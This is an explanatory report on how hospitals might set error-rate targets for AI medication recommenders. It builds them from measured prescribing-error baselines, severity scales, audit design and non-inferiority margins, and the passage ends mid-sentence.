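# Setting error-rate targets for AI medication advice from hospital medication-error rates

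## Medication errors, AI recommenders and the idea of a baseline target

A medication error is a preventable failure in prescribing, dispensing, giving or monitoring a drug, whether or not it harms the patient. Hospitals have counted these errors for decades but have not eliminated them. Some clinicians now use artificial intelligence (AI) to propose drugs and doses, and hospitals that allow this must decide how often the software may be wrong. One proposal is to measure how often clinicians get comparable decisions wrong, use that rate as a baseline, and reject any AI system that does worse. How sensible this is depends on what counts as an error and which part of the work the AI system does.

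### One order, from prescription to monitoring

Heparin, which keeps blood from clotting, is among the riskiest drugs used in hospitals, according to *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer on PSNet, the US government's patient-safety site. The dose depends on the patient's weight. Too much causes bleeding and too little lets clots form, so staff have to keep testing how well the blood clots.

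Suppose a doctor admits a patient with a clot in the leg. She chooses heparin and sets its dose, frequency and duration. She may calculate the dose from an old weight, type an extra zero, or overlook another anti-clotting drug the patient already takes. On a ward with paper charts, a clerk then copies out the order and may misread it. Electronic records have reduced both ordering and copying errors, though some persist.

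Next a pharmacist checks the order for allergies and for interactions with the patient's other drugs. The way pharmacists do this varies between hospitals. *Resolution rate of prescribing errors after advice from a specialised hospital pharmacist* describes how pharmacists at Erasmus MC, a Dutch university hospital, work through computer alerts on inpatient prescriptions and step in where an alert points to a real problem. In the hospitals covered by *Prevalence and Causes of Prescribing Errors*, the PROTECT study of trainee doctors, ward pharmacists read through the prescription charts themselves. Either way, the pharmacist may spot the extra zero. When the pharmacy then releases the drug, somebody can pick the wrong strength or quantity.

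The nurse who sets up the infusion may notice that the dose looks wrong and call the pharmacy. She may also set the pump to the wrong rate, and usually nobody catches that mistake before it reaches the patient. The last stage is monitoring, where a doctor can make an error by never ordering the clotting test or by not acting on an abnormal result. Good monitoring can't undo an overdose, but it can limit the harm.

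Interception means that a pharmacist, nurse or other check catches an error before it reaches the patient. In *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (1995), the ADE Prevention Study Group followed 4,031 adult admissions to two hospitals over six months. Of the errors that led to preventable injuries, 56% arose at ordering, 34% at administration, 6% at transcription and 4% at dispensing. Staff intercepted 48% of the ordering errors and none of the administration errors. The numbers are old, and electronic ordering has since changed the first stage. Still, one would expect this pattern from the order of the steps, and *Medication‐related incidents at 19 hospitals* also describes administration as the stage where staff are least likely to catch a mistake in time.

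An AI system that proposes doses works at the ordering stage, so in a hospital its errors are still subject to the later checks. The hospital must therefore choose whether to count wrong orders as they leave the prescriber or only those that reach a patient. On the 1995 figures, the first count would be roughly double the second, at least for errors capable of causing injury. Current figures are harder to find. *Prevalence and economic burden of medication errors in the NHS in England* (2018), which estimated the national total, says that staff probably catch many errors before they reach the patient, but that the number is unknown.

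### Errors, harm and severity

The US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP) defines medication errors broadly. Its *About Medication Errors* includes any preventable event that may lead to inappropriate use of a drug or to harm, even one far from the bedside, such as a confusing label.

A prescribing error is a medication error made in choosing or writing the order, such as a wrong drug, a wrong dose or a missed interaction. Researchers have argued about exactly what should count. *Prevalence and types of prescribing errors made by non-medical prescribers* (Koskiniemi, Syyrilä and colleagues, 2026), a plan for a systematic review, adopts a definition from 2000 that the PROTECT and Erasmus MC researchers also used. Under it, a prescribing error is an unintended result of the prescribing decision or the writing of the order that makes timely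 and effective treatment less likely, or raises the risk of harm, compared with generally accepted practice. Because the comparison is with generally accepted practice, a doctor who writes a brand name where the hospital prefers the generic one breaks a hospital rule but doesn't make a prescribing error under this definition.

Harm is counted separately from error. An adverse drug event is harm to a patient from a drug, whether or not an error caused it. A patient with no known allergy who reacts badly to a correct prescription has had an adverse drug event without an error. If a pharmacist corrects a heparin overdose before dispensing it, there has been an error but no adverse drug event. PSNet calls this a potential adverse drug event, and uses the same term when the wrong dose reaches the patient but by luck causes no injury. It also classes an adverse drug event as "ameliorable" if staff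 could have reduced the harm but not prevented it entirely, such as when a patient bleeds on heparin because nobody acted on an abnormal test.

The number of medication errors can be very different from the number of injuries. *Relationship between medication errors and adverse drug events* (1995) found 530 medication errors in 10,070 orders over 51 days on three medical units of a Boston hospital. More than half of the errors involved a missing dose. The study also found 25 adverse drug events, only five of which came from errors, so fewer than one error in a hundred injured anybody. A hospital that judged an AI system by injuries alone would miss nearly all of its errors.

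The usual severity scale is the NCC MERP index (2022), which runs from A to I. The heparin cases in the table are illustrations.

| Category | What happened | Example with heparin |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could cause an error; none has occurred | Two strengths in near-identical vials share a shelf |
| B | An error occurred but did not reach the patient | The pharmacist corrects a tenfold overdose |
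| C | The error reached the patient and did no harm | A dose comes an hour late, with no effect |
| D | The error reached the patient, and staff had to monitor to confirm that it did no harm, or intervene to prevent harm | After a double dose, extra tests show no bleeding |
| E | Temporary harm that required intervention | A bleed stops once the doctor reverses the drug |
| F | Temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or prolonged one | The bleed keeps the patient in for four more days |
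| G | Permanent harm | A bleed in the brain leaves the patient unable to speak |
| H | The patient needed an intervention to stay alive | The team resuscitates the patient after a massive bleed |
| I | Death | The patient dies of the bleed |

In categories E, F, G and I it is enough that the error may have contributed to the harm.

The index grades errors by outcome, so the grade depends partly on luck. A tenfold overdose is category B if the pharmacist catches it before it reaches the patient, but may be category I if she misses it. Potential harm matters more for judging an AI system, because the hospital wants to know what would have happened if everyone had followed the advice. A serious error here is therefore one that could cause lasting harm (category G), require life-saving treatment (H) or cause death (I) if it reached the patient. Others use a lower threshold. *Computerized Clinical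 Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a US government evidence review, defines "serious" to include harm that led to substantial intervention or a prolonged recovery, which would cover much of category F.

Omissions need to be considered separately. An omission is a failure to recommend something the patient needed, such as a test, a drug or stopping a drug. PSNet's *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019) gives the example of a patient who has a joint replaced but is not prescribed protection against clots. NCC MERP treats an omission as an error that reaches the patient, so it can never count as a harmless Category B error. Omissions are also hard to intercept, because a pharmacist reviewing orders has no order to query.

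### What an AI recommender does

An AI recommender proposes a drug, dose, renewal or change of treatment for a particular patient, based on facts such as diagnoses, laboratory results and current medicines. Hospitals have used simpler decision support for decades, mostly software with explicit rules, such as a warning against penicillin when the record lists a penicillin allergy. A pharmacist can read such a rule and see whether it is right. Newer systems learn from large numbers of examples, and often nobody can inspect the reasoning behind a particular dose in the same way. The hospital has to review a series of recommendations and count the bad ones, so it is natural to ask for an error rate.

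In the simplest arrangement, software gives advice that a clinician accepts or rejects. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the example of software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a clinician to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The guidance sets out which software the FDA does not regulate as a medical device. One condition for this exclusion is that the clinician can independently review the basis for the recommendation. Software for urgent decisions fails that condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time for that review.

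A clinician's signature gives some protection, but the FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. It can lead a clinician to follow bad advice, or to do nothing because no prompt appeared. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW School of Pharmacy, 2026) reports a study of OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, in which the errors included a dangerously high drug dose.

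Software can also check orders that a person has written. It may warn of an interaction or an allergy, or flag low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin. This is part of a pharmacist's job. The software's typical mistakes are missing a problem and raising a false alarm, and clinicians who see too many warnings start to ignore them. Its error rate should be compared with how often human checkers miss problems, rather than how often doctors prescribe wrongly.

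Some decisions take effect without a clinician. In Utah, an AI chatbot called Doctronic has renewed prescriptions online since January 2026, under a state programme that waives some laws for AI companies. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone (2026) reported in July that doctors were reviewing every order in the opening phase and that the company expected to move soon to fully automated renewals. Outside a hospital, there are also fewer people to notice a mistake after the drug is prescribed. A pharmacist still dispenses it, but patients or their carers give it.

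The American Medical Association (AMA) has tried to name these differences for billing purposes. Under its *CPT Appendix S*, which an AMA panel revised in May 2026, software that independently recommends a specific treatment counts as "autonomous" even at Level I, where a clinician must decide whether to carry out the recommendation. At Level II, the action will go ahead, but a clinician gets a reasonable chance to stop it first. At Level III, the software automatically starts the action, which continues unless a clinician intervenes. The label "autonomous" therefore doesn't show whether anybody looks at an order before it takes effect, which anyone setting an error-rate target needs to know.

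### The basic argument and its assumptions

The case for a baseline target goes like this:

1. Clinicians already get some share of their medication decisions wrong, and a hospital can measure that share. This is the baseline error rate.
2. Suppose an AI recommender handles the same decisions, gets a smaller share wrong, and makes errors whose consequences are no worse.
3. Patients are then better off with the recommender than without it, as far as medication errors go.
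4. A recommender that errs more often than the baseline has no such claim. The baseline can therefore serve as a ceiling: the hospital sets its error-rate target, the highest error rate at which it will let the recommender be used, no higher than that.

Step 2 needs its condition about consequences because a recommender that makes fewer errors than clinicians can still do more harm. For example, clinicians might get 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong and the recommender 400. If the recommender's errors are twice as harmful on average, and a clinician's average error counts as one unit of harm, the recommender does 400 × 2 = 800 units of harm, compared with 500 for the clinicians.

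Part of the argument's appeal is that software would have to meet no higher standard than people do. Perrone reports that Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and other expert critics of the Utah programme do not oppose AI prescribing but want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. They point to the years of testing and training that doctors complete before being licensed, whereas a baseline target compares results.

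The argument depends on five assumptions. The first is that the decisions are comparable. Renewing a stable patient's blood-pressure tablets is easier than choosing a heparin dose on admission. Koskiniemi and colleagues similarly distinguish human prescribers who prescribe independently from those with supplementary rights, who may, for instance, renew a prescription that somebody else started.

Errors also have to be counted in comparable ways. *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool* treated any departure from British or local prescribing guidance as an error, and a dose as wrong if it was more than 10% outside the recommended range. *Prescribing errors in electronic prescriptions for outpatients intercepted by pharmacists*, a study at a Chinese women and children's hospital, allowed a tolerance of 20%, so a dose 15% too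 high could be an error in the first study but acceptable in the second. The second study also excluded omitted drugs, partly because patients might have had the medicine at home.

Severity must match too, or the overall rate hides the difference illustrated by the 800 and 500 units. *Prevalence and economic burden of medication errors in the NHS in England* estimates that 72% of errors have little or no potential for harm. Two systems with the same total can still differ a great deal in the number of errors with more potential for harm.

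The argument also assumes a fixed baseline, but hospitals can change quickly. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* reports that the share of non-federal US acute-care hospitals with a certified electronic record rose from 59% to 97% between 2013 and 2014. The same review found moderately strong evidence that electronic ordering with decision support is associated with fewer medication errors. The recommender can also change whenever its supplier updates the model.

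Finally, every error rate, human or AI, depends on someone's ability to recognise errors. At Erasmus MC, a doctor and a hospital pharmacist decided which alerts pointed to genuine prescribing errors. If reviewers cannot tell that a dose is wrong, they count it as a correct decision.

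## Finding the baseline error rate that fits the task

The error rates a hospital could use as its baseline vary widely across published research. *Dispensing error rates in pharmacy* (2024), a review of 62 studies, reports a pooled rate of 1.6%. In *Global Prevalence and Associated Factors of Medication Errors in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) combined 61 studies from 29 countries and estimated that 54% of children in hospital experience at least one medication error. The two figures describe different stages of the work, but this explains only part of the gap. For prescribing errors alone, the studies in Chen and colleagues' review range from 0.54% of prescriptions on a general ward in the United States to 65.6% in a neonatal intensive care unit in India.

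The table below compares these rates with some others. The PROTECT figures, from *Prevalence and Causes of Prescribing Errors*, cover adult wards in Scotland. Berdot, Gillaizeau and colleagues (2013), in *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients*, reviewed studies in which an observer watched staff give drugs. The Indian figure comes from a 2025 review of 40 studies, published by Deepak Govil and colleagues in the *Indian Journal of Critical Care Medicine*. Verma (2026), in *Indian Hospitals Face 34 Percent Medication Error Rate*, reports the review's median, 34%, without saying what it is a percentage of, while South First's *Wrong doses to mistimed drugs* (2026) interprets it as a share of patients. A hospital would need to establish the denominator before using the figure.

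| Stage | Unit counted | Detection method | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing | Items prescribed to adults | Chart review by ward pharmacists | 7.5% of 44,726 | *Prevalence and Causes of Prescribing Errors* |
| Prescribing | Patient charts with at least one error | Chart review by ward pharmacists | 36.1% of 4,710 | *Prevalence and Causes of Prescribing Errors* |
| Prescribing | Children's prescriptions | Mostly record review | 28%, pooled | Chen and colleagues |
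| Dispensing | Mostly dispensed items | Varied | 1.6%, pooled | *Dispensing error rates in pharmacy* |
| Administration | Opportunities for error, excluding timing errors | Direct observation | 10.5%, median | Berdot and colleagues |
| Administration | Doses given to children | Mostly direct observation | 32%, pooled | Chen and colleagues |
| Any stage | Children with at least one error | Mostly record review | 54%, pooled | Chen and colleagues |
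| Any stage | Probably patients | Varied | 34%, median | Verma; South First |

### What counts as an error

Nurses often give drugs early or late, and a measured error rate can be several times higher if those doses count as errors. Berdot, Sabatier and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of drug administration errors in a teaching hospital*, sent a pharmacist on 72 drug rounds in a Paris hospital. She watched 28 nurses prepare and give drugs, then compared her notes with the doctors' orders. The nurses made at least one error in 415 of 1,501 opportunities for error, or 27.6%. Most of the errors were doses given more than an hour before or after the scheduled time. Without those, the rate was 7.5%.

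Reviews covering many hospitals show a similar drop when timing errors are excluded. Assunção-Costa, de Sousa and colleagues (2022), in *Drug administration errors in Latin America*, found a median error rate of 32% across ten studies, and 9.7% without timing errors. In Berdot and colleagues' 2013 review, the medians were 25.2% with timing errors and 10.5% without, although the two figures come from different sets of studies. An AI system that recommends a drug doesn't control when a nurse gives it, so its baseline should exclude timing errors.

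The Paris figure of 7.5% matches the PROTECT figure only by coincidence. The Paris study measured how often nurses departed from an order, while PROTECT, in Scotland, measured how often doctors wrote a wrong one.

Definitions of prescribing errors vary just as much. Al-Jeraisy, Alanazi and Abolfotouh (2011), in *Medication prescribing errors in a pediatric inpatient tertiary care setting*, found 56 errors per 100 orders on children's wards in Riyadh. Their definition included illegible handwriting, incomplete orders and non-standard abbreviations that needed interpretation. Of the 1,333 errors, 271 were orders that left out the route (such as by mouth or into a vein) and 272 were problems of clarity. Only 41 were a wrong choice of drug, fewer than two per 100 orders. Software that fills in a structured electronic order can't produce illegible handwriting, and the form can require it to state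 a route, so almost any such system would look good against a baseline of 56 errors per 100 orders.

The PROTECT researchers sorted their 3,364 errors by type, so their data can give different baselines for different kinds of software. Leaving out the 861 errors that were incomplete prescriptions, inappropriate abbreviations, missing signatures, illegible entries or missing instructions lowers the rate from 7.5% to 5.6% of items. Another 963 errors were omitted drugs. These belong in the baseline for a system that proposes a patient's whole treatment, but not for one that only sets the dose of a drug a doctor has already chosen. Leaving them out as well lowers the rate to 3.4%, less than half the original.

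### The unit in the denominator

The same PROTECT errors affected 7.5% of prescribed items but 36.1% of charts. A chart has more chances to contain an error because it lists several drugs, about 9.5 on average. If every item had the same independent 7.5% chance of being wrong, the share of charts with at least one error would be

1 − (1 − 0.075)^9.5 ≈ 0.52, or 52%.

The actual share was well below that, which suggests that errors cluster, with several for some patients and none for many others. Part of the gap is because charts differ in length, and a long chart with many errors still counts only once. Affected charts had two errors each on average. In an extreme case, one patient's name was attached to someone else's prescription list, which produced 16 errors.

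A recommender that makes one drug decision at a time should be compared with the error rate per item. A system that got a third of its doses wrong would pass if it were compared with the 36% rate per chart. The rate per chart makes more sense for software that reviews a patient's entire medication list and produces a single result for the whole list.

*How to get over with medication errors underestimation* (Mansouri, Moazzeni and colleagues, 2024) reports very different error rates for the same 525 intravenous doses, observed in three bone marrow transplant wards in Tehran. The researchers found 1,568 errors in preparing and giving the doses, or 298 errors per 100 doses, since one dose can go wrong in several ways. As a share of the 5,347 errors that could have happened with those drugs, the rate was 29.3%. At least one error occurred in 98.8% of doses, but nurses gave the wrong amount of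 drug only 16 times, or in about 3% of doses. Many of the other errors involved things like infusion speed, storage and the volume of fluid used to dissolve the drug.

Even specialists can mix up these units. Chen and colleagues define the prescribing error rate as the share of prescriptions with at least one error, but they include the Riyadh figure of 56%, which is based on the number of errors rather than the number of faulty orders. Al-Jeraisy and colleagues had warned that counting this way might overstate the rate and make it difficult to compare with other studies. One study among 35 hardly changes the pooled result, but a hospital that used it as its baseline would be using the wrong number.

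The pooled 28% is closer to the result of a typical study than to the risk for a typical prescription. Adding up the errors and the children's prescriptions across the 35 studies gives 35,016 out of 247,056, or 14%. The pooled figure is twice as high because, when results differ as widely as these do, the statistical model gives a small study nearly as much weight as a very large one. Chen and colleagues advise readers to treat their results as overall trends and not as precise estimates for every children's ward.

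A published error rate also may not use the denominator it appears to use. In observation studies, the usual denominator is the number of opportunities for error, which is all the doses ordered plus any given without an order. Some researchers instead divide by the doses they observed. For their 2013 review, Berdot and colleagues found 23 publications that appeared to do this and wrote to the researchers to check. Nine turned out to have used opportunities for error, five confirmed that they had used observed doses, and the other nine didn't answer. The median error rate, excluding timing errors, was 19.7% in the studies that used observed doses and 10.5% in those that used opportunities, though other differences between the studies may explain some of that gap.

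### How errors come to light

Hospitals mainly find medication errors in three ways. In direct observation, someone watches staff prepare and give drugs, as the pharmacist did in Paris. In a chart audit, a pharmacist or doctor reads the orders against the patient's record. Incident reports depend on staff filling in a form when they notice something has gone wrong.

In a comparison by Flynn and colleagues (2002), cited by Mansouri and colleagues, direct observation detected administration errors at 16 times the rate of chart review and 365 times the rate of incident reports.

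Few errors end up in reports because someone has to notice the error, realise that it counts, find the time to report it and expect some good to come of it. For *A Qualitative Exploration of the Perspectives on Medication Error Among Healthcare Professionals* (2026), Buragohain, Sarma and colleagues interviewed 26 doctors, nurses and pharmacists at an Indian hospital. One nurse said that when a mistake doesn't reach the patient, staff tend to "breathe a sigh of relief and move on". Another had reported an error once or twice and never learned what the administration did about it. Several participants didn't know how to report an error, and many believed that they only had to report harmful ones.

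*Proportion of medication error reporting and associated factors among nurses* describes a survey of 300 Iranian nurses who acknowledged an average of 19.5 errors each over three months but had reported only 1.3, or one in fifteen. The 19.5 figure excludes errors the nurses never noticed.

Suppose that doctors at some hospital get 6% of their orders wrong and that staff report one error in fifteen. The incident reports will show an error rate of 0.4%. If the hospital adopts that as its baseline and asks experts to review an AI recommender's output, a recommender that is wrong 3% of the time will fail badly, even though it would halve the number of errors.

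Counting the recommender's errors through incident reports as well could make the comparison worse, because automation bias may make staff less likely to notice the software's errors than a colleague's. If the recommender is wrong 12% of the time and staff report one in forty of its errors, its reported rate is 0.3%, and it passes despite having twice the doctors' true error rate. Incident reports can still alert a hospital to kinds of error that nobody had thought of, but they can't supply the rate. For much the same reason, Chen and colleagues excluded studies that relied only on voluntary reports.

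Better detection can also make a hospital seem to be getting worse. In the children's review, the pooled prescribing error rate was 18% in studies from 2000 to 2012 and 32% in those from 2013 onwards. Chen and colleagues suggest that improved detection and reporting may partly explain the increase. A baseline from a period when few people looked for errors is therefore a poor match for a recommender whose every output gets close attention.

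Direct observation did best in Flynn's results, but it misses prescribing errors because the observer checks what the nurse does against what the doctor ordered. If a doctor orders ten times the right dose of heparin and the nurse gives exactly that, the observer records a correct administration. Someone with the right training has to read the order together with the patient's weight, test results, diagnoses and other drugs to find the doctor's mistake. The PROTECT study worked roughly this way. Ward pharmacists recorded the errors they found during their usual checks, and a researcher checked how reliable the reporting was in a random 10% of cases. Busy pharmacists presumably miss some errors, so the true rate may well have been higher than 7.5%.

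### Choosing a comparison for an AI recommender

A drug recommender takes over part of the prescriber's job, so prescribing errors are the natural comparison. A figure for medication errors at all stages would be too lenient. For example, a hospital might find errors in 20% of its drug treatments, counting prescribing, dispensing and administration together, while its doctors get 7.5% of orders wrong. A recommender that is wrong 12% of the time would beat the 20% figure but leave patients worse off, because they would get more bad orders and the pharmacy and nurses would still make their own mistakes.

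The baseline should also come from similar patients and prescribers. *Prevalence and Causes of Prescribing Errors* found errors in 9.3% of items in teaching hospitals and 5.3% in district hospitals. Teaching hospitals still had 1.8 times as many errors after adjustment for ward type, patient turnover, number of medicines and several other factors. Consultants, the most senior doctors, got 6.3% of items wrong, compared with 8.6% for doctors in their second year after qualifying. This doesn't prove that consultants are more careful, since they may prescribe for different patients. But if the software will replace consultants' decisions, a rate based mainly on junior doctors is the wrong baseline.

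Some kinds of order are also much more error-prone than others. *Prevalence and types of medication errors in pro re nata medication orders* cites, in its introduction, a study of a large intensive care unit in Saudi Arabia where 89% of orders for drugs that nurses give only as needed, such as painkillers, had at least one error, often because the documentation was incomplete or the frequency was unclear. The route also matters, at least when nurses give the drugs. In Berdot and colleagues' Paris study, the odds of an error were about three times as high for injections as for drugs taken by mouth.

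Hospital rates don't transfer easily to patients who live at home. *Prevalence, contributing factors, and interventions to reduce medication errors* (Naseralallah, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 studies of outpatient clinics and similar services, which found errors in 23% to 92% of prescribed drugs. Several of the studies covered a single kind of treatment, such as chemotherapy or HIV drugs. That range does not provide a baseline for software that renews blood-pressure tablets.

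The PROTECT data are also old. They date from 2010 and 2011, and the illegible entries show that doctors were still writing at least some orders by hand. However, *Hospital-wide interventions for reducing or preventing in-hospital prescribing errors* (2025) concluded that prescribing error rates have stayed largely unchanged in everyday practice, despite measures that worked in trials. The old figures may therefore still be close to current rates, but no hospital can assume that they describe its own wards.

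For adult inpatients, the published error rates per item are fairly consistent. The PROTECT paper cites a review of 65 studies with a median of 7%, and a study of 20 English hospitals, called EQUIP, that found errors in 8.9% of medication orders. A rate of 7% to 9% is a reasonable first guess for general prescribing on adult wards. This range is also useful for checking local measurements, since a hospital that gets 0.5% or 40% has probably used an unusual definition of error or an unusual method of finding errors.

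### A local baseline audit

The safest baseline is one that the hospital measures itself, on the decisions the recommender will take over. The audit could go as follows.

1. Describe the decision and the case mix. The hospital writes down which patients, drugs and kinds of decision the recommender will handle. It should also run the recommender silently on past cases, with no effect on care, to see which ones it hands to a clinician instead of deciding. This handing over is called escalation. If the recommender escalates the hard cases, the fair baseline is how well clinicians did on the easier ones that remain.

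2. Fix the error definition before anyone looks at a case. The definition that the PROTECT researchers used, based on generally accepted practice, is a good start but leaves a lot open. Reviewers need to know which guidelines apply, how far a dose may stray from the recommended range, and whether an incomplete order counts. They should try the rules on a few dozen cases first and rewrite whatever causes confusion. They should also record how much harm each error could have done, since the hospital will need this when it sets the target.

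3. Draw a random sample of decisions, starting from patients and not from orders. A sample of orders can't reveal a drug that nobody ordered, and omitted drugs were the most common type of error in the PROTECT study, at 28.6%. It also helps to limit how many decisions come from one patient. In one of the American studies that Naseralallah and colleagues reviewed, the researchers took no more than three prescriptions per patient so that clustered errors would not distort the result.

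4. Cover enough of the year. The PROTECT pharmacists collected data for one week of each month over 14 months. After adjustment for other factors, the error rate in December was 1.63 times the August rate, while September's was only 0.77 times. A hospital that audited only in September would have found about half as many errors as one that audited only in December. Nights and weekends need to be in the sample too. Al-Jeraisy and colleagues collected most of their orders during the day and thought that more serious mistakes might happen later. All the decisions should date from before the recommender goes live, because afterwards its suggestions will influence what doctors prescribe.

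5. Blind the reviewers. They should be clinicians qualified to make the decision themselves, and they should see the patient's record as it stood at that moment, without knowing how things turned out. A reviewer who knows that the patient later bled will find it hard to judge the heparin dose fairly. The hospital can mix the doctors' decisions with the recommender's output from the silent run, put them all in the same format and remove the names. The same people then judge both by the same rules, without knowing which is which. Two reviewers should assess each case independently and a third should settle any disagreement, since even experts will not always agree.

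6. Put an interval around the result. The audit covers only a sample, so the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower than the one it finds.

The case mix in the first step can change the answer a great deal. Suppose clinicians get 4% of renewals wrong and 12% of new orders on admission. If the hospital handles equal numbers of each, its overall error rate is 8%. But if nine in ten of the recommender's cases will be renewals, the right baseline is

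0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 12% = 4.8%.

A recommender that is wrong on 6% of those cases beats the hospital's overall error rate but does worse than clinicians would on the same cases.

Suppose reviewers audit 2,000 orders and find 120 errors, a rate of 6%. The standard error is √(0.06 × 0.94 / 2,000), or about 0.53 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval from 5.0% to 7.0%. This formula becomes unreliable when there are very few errors, and an exact binomial interval, the kind Naseralallah and colleagues calculated, is then a better choice.

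Both methods assume that the orders are independent, and the PROTECT charts suggest that they aren't. If the 2,000 orders came from 200 patients, ten each, the audit contains less information than 2,000 independent orders would. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of orders per patient and ρ measures how strongly errors cluster within patients, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The hospital can estimate ρ from its own data. With a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 2,000 orders then carry about as much information as 1,050 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 4.6% and 7.4%. A recommender with a true error rate of 7% might be better or worse than these doctors, and the hospital would need a larger audit to find out.

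## Turning the baseline into a target

If a hospital's audit finds errors in 7.5% of orders, as the PROTECT study did, an AI recommender that is wrong 7% of the time beats the baseline. The hospital may still want an improvement of more than half a percentage point, or it may be willing to accept slightly more errors in return for faster care. It also has to account for differences in how serious errors are, cases the recommender declines, and orders that pharmacists and nurses later correct.

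### Choosing the rule

The most lenient rule allows the recommender to be slightly worse than the doctors. Drug regulators call this non-inferiority, which a company demonstrates by showing that its new drug is not worse than an established one by more than a margin fixed in advance. With a margin of one percentage point, the target is 8.5%. A stricter rule requires the recommender to beat the baseline error rate of 7.5%. An even stricter rule requires it to beat the baseline by a set factor, so a factor of two gives a target of 3.75%. Each target applies to the true error rate, so the hospital has to review enough cases to rule out a true rate above the target.

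Those figures are for a recommender that can make every kind of error the doctors made. If the recommender can't make clerical errors, the fairer starting point is the 5.6% that remains without them, and half of that is 2.8%.

Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, raise the possibility that software slightly less accurate than doctors could still be worth having if it relieves overworked staff. Drug trials use non-inferiority margins for similar trade-offs, but there is no formula for choosing one. The European Medicines Agency requires companies to justify the margin on both clinical and statistical grounds and says that no rule covers every clinical situation. The FDA defines its clinical margin as the largest clinically acceptable difference. According to Pink Sheet's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority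 Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, drug companies complained that this definition was unclear and subjective, but the FDA kept it. The complaint was reasonable, but no definition can remove the subjectivity, because choosing a margin means judging how much harm to accept in exchange for some other benefit.

The margin is easier to judge when converted into orders. In a hospital that writes 100,000 orders a year, a margin of one percentage point means 1,000 more wrong orders. If nobody can say what patients get in return, the margin should be zero.

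French transport law is less flexible. It requires new trams, metros and similar systems to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to existing ones. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the state's technical service for guided transport, explains how to prove this. A new tram line may prevent road accidents by drawing people out of their cars, but the operator can't count that in the tram's favour, because STRMTG believes this would lower the safety of future systems. By the same reasoning, a hospital couldn't use shorter waiting times to justify extra dosing errors. That seems the better default for drug orders, since the hospital gets much of the benefit from saved time while patients bear the errors.

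Margins can also add up over successive updates. Suppose a recommender starts with an error rate of 7.5%, and the hospital accepts any update that is no more than 0.5 percentage points worse than the previous version. Six updates, each 0.4 points worse than the last, would all pass and raise the error rate to 9.9%. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this "bio-creep", a term from drug development. In their simulations, it happened regularly under simple approval policies.

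Comparing every update with the original baseline prevents small declines from adding up over successive updates. But a supplier that submits enough updates will eventually get a bad one approved by chance. Feng and colleagues therefore also limit the risk of wrong approvals across the whole series of tests. They count an update as acceptable only if it is non-inferior on every measure and superior on at least one. For a drug recommender, the measures could be all errors, serious errors and omissions.

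### A separate ceiling for serious errors

An overall target treats a missing signature and a tenfold heparin overdose as one error each. To set a ceiling for serious errors, the hospital needs to know how many of its doctors' errors are serious. Ashcroft, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *Prevalence, Nature, Severity and Risk Factors for Prescribing Errors in Hospital Inpatients*, provide a first estimate from the EQUIP study's 124,260 orders. Panels of clinicians and pharmacists graded 41.1% of the errors as minor, 51.6% as significant and 7.3% as serious or potentially life-threatening. Applied to a baseline of 7.5%, the last share gives

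7.5% × 7.3% ≈ 0.55% of orders.

The panels' scale may not match the definition of a serious error used here, so the hospital should replace 0.55% with the figure from its own audit.

The table applies the EQUIP shares to 10,000 orders by doctors and compares them with an invented recommender.

| Severity | Doctors' errors | Recommender's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 308 | 100 |
| Significant | 387 | 160 |
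| Serious | 55 | 90 |
| All | 750 | 350 |

The recommender's overall error rate is 3.5%, which meets even the 3.75% target. But 0.9% of its orders contain a serious error, well above the 0.55% ceiling, so the hospital should reject it.

Overall and serious error rates can easily diverge like this. Ashcroft and colleagues found errors in 13.3% of orders written on admission and 7.5% of new orders during the stay, but the odds that an error was serious rather than minor were less than half as high for admission orders as for new orders during the stay. Software that mainly corrected admission orders could therefore greatly reduce total errors without preventing many serious ones. The odds of a serious error also varied by drug type, and were about 12 times as high for heart and circulation drugs and 16 times as high for hormone-related drugs as for gut drugs.

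Another approach is to weight each error by severity and add up the weights, so that a lower score is better. Suppose a minor error counts as 1 and a significant one as 5. If a serious error counts as 20, the recommender does better than the doctors in the table, scoring 2,700 to their 3,343. If a serious error counts as 50, it does worse, scoring 5,400 to their 4,993. The result changes at a weight of about 38, and few committees could agree on whether the right weight is above or below that. Separate ceilings avoid the problem because a recommender that exceeds the ceiling on serious errors fails whatever the weights. STRMTG similarly does not let an operator offset a weakness in preventing collective accidents, such as derailments and fires, with gains on individual ones, such as a tram hitting a pedestrian.

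Weights are still useful for deciding how the recommender should behave when it is unsure. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, start from a classic rule in medical decision theory, which is to treat when the probability of disease exceeds

harm / (harm + benefit).

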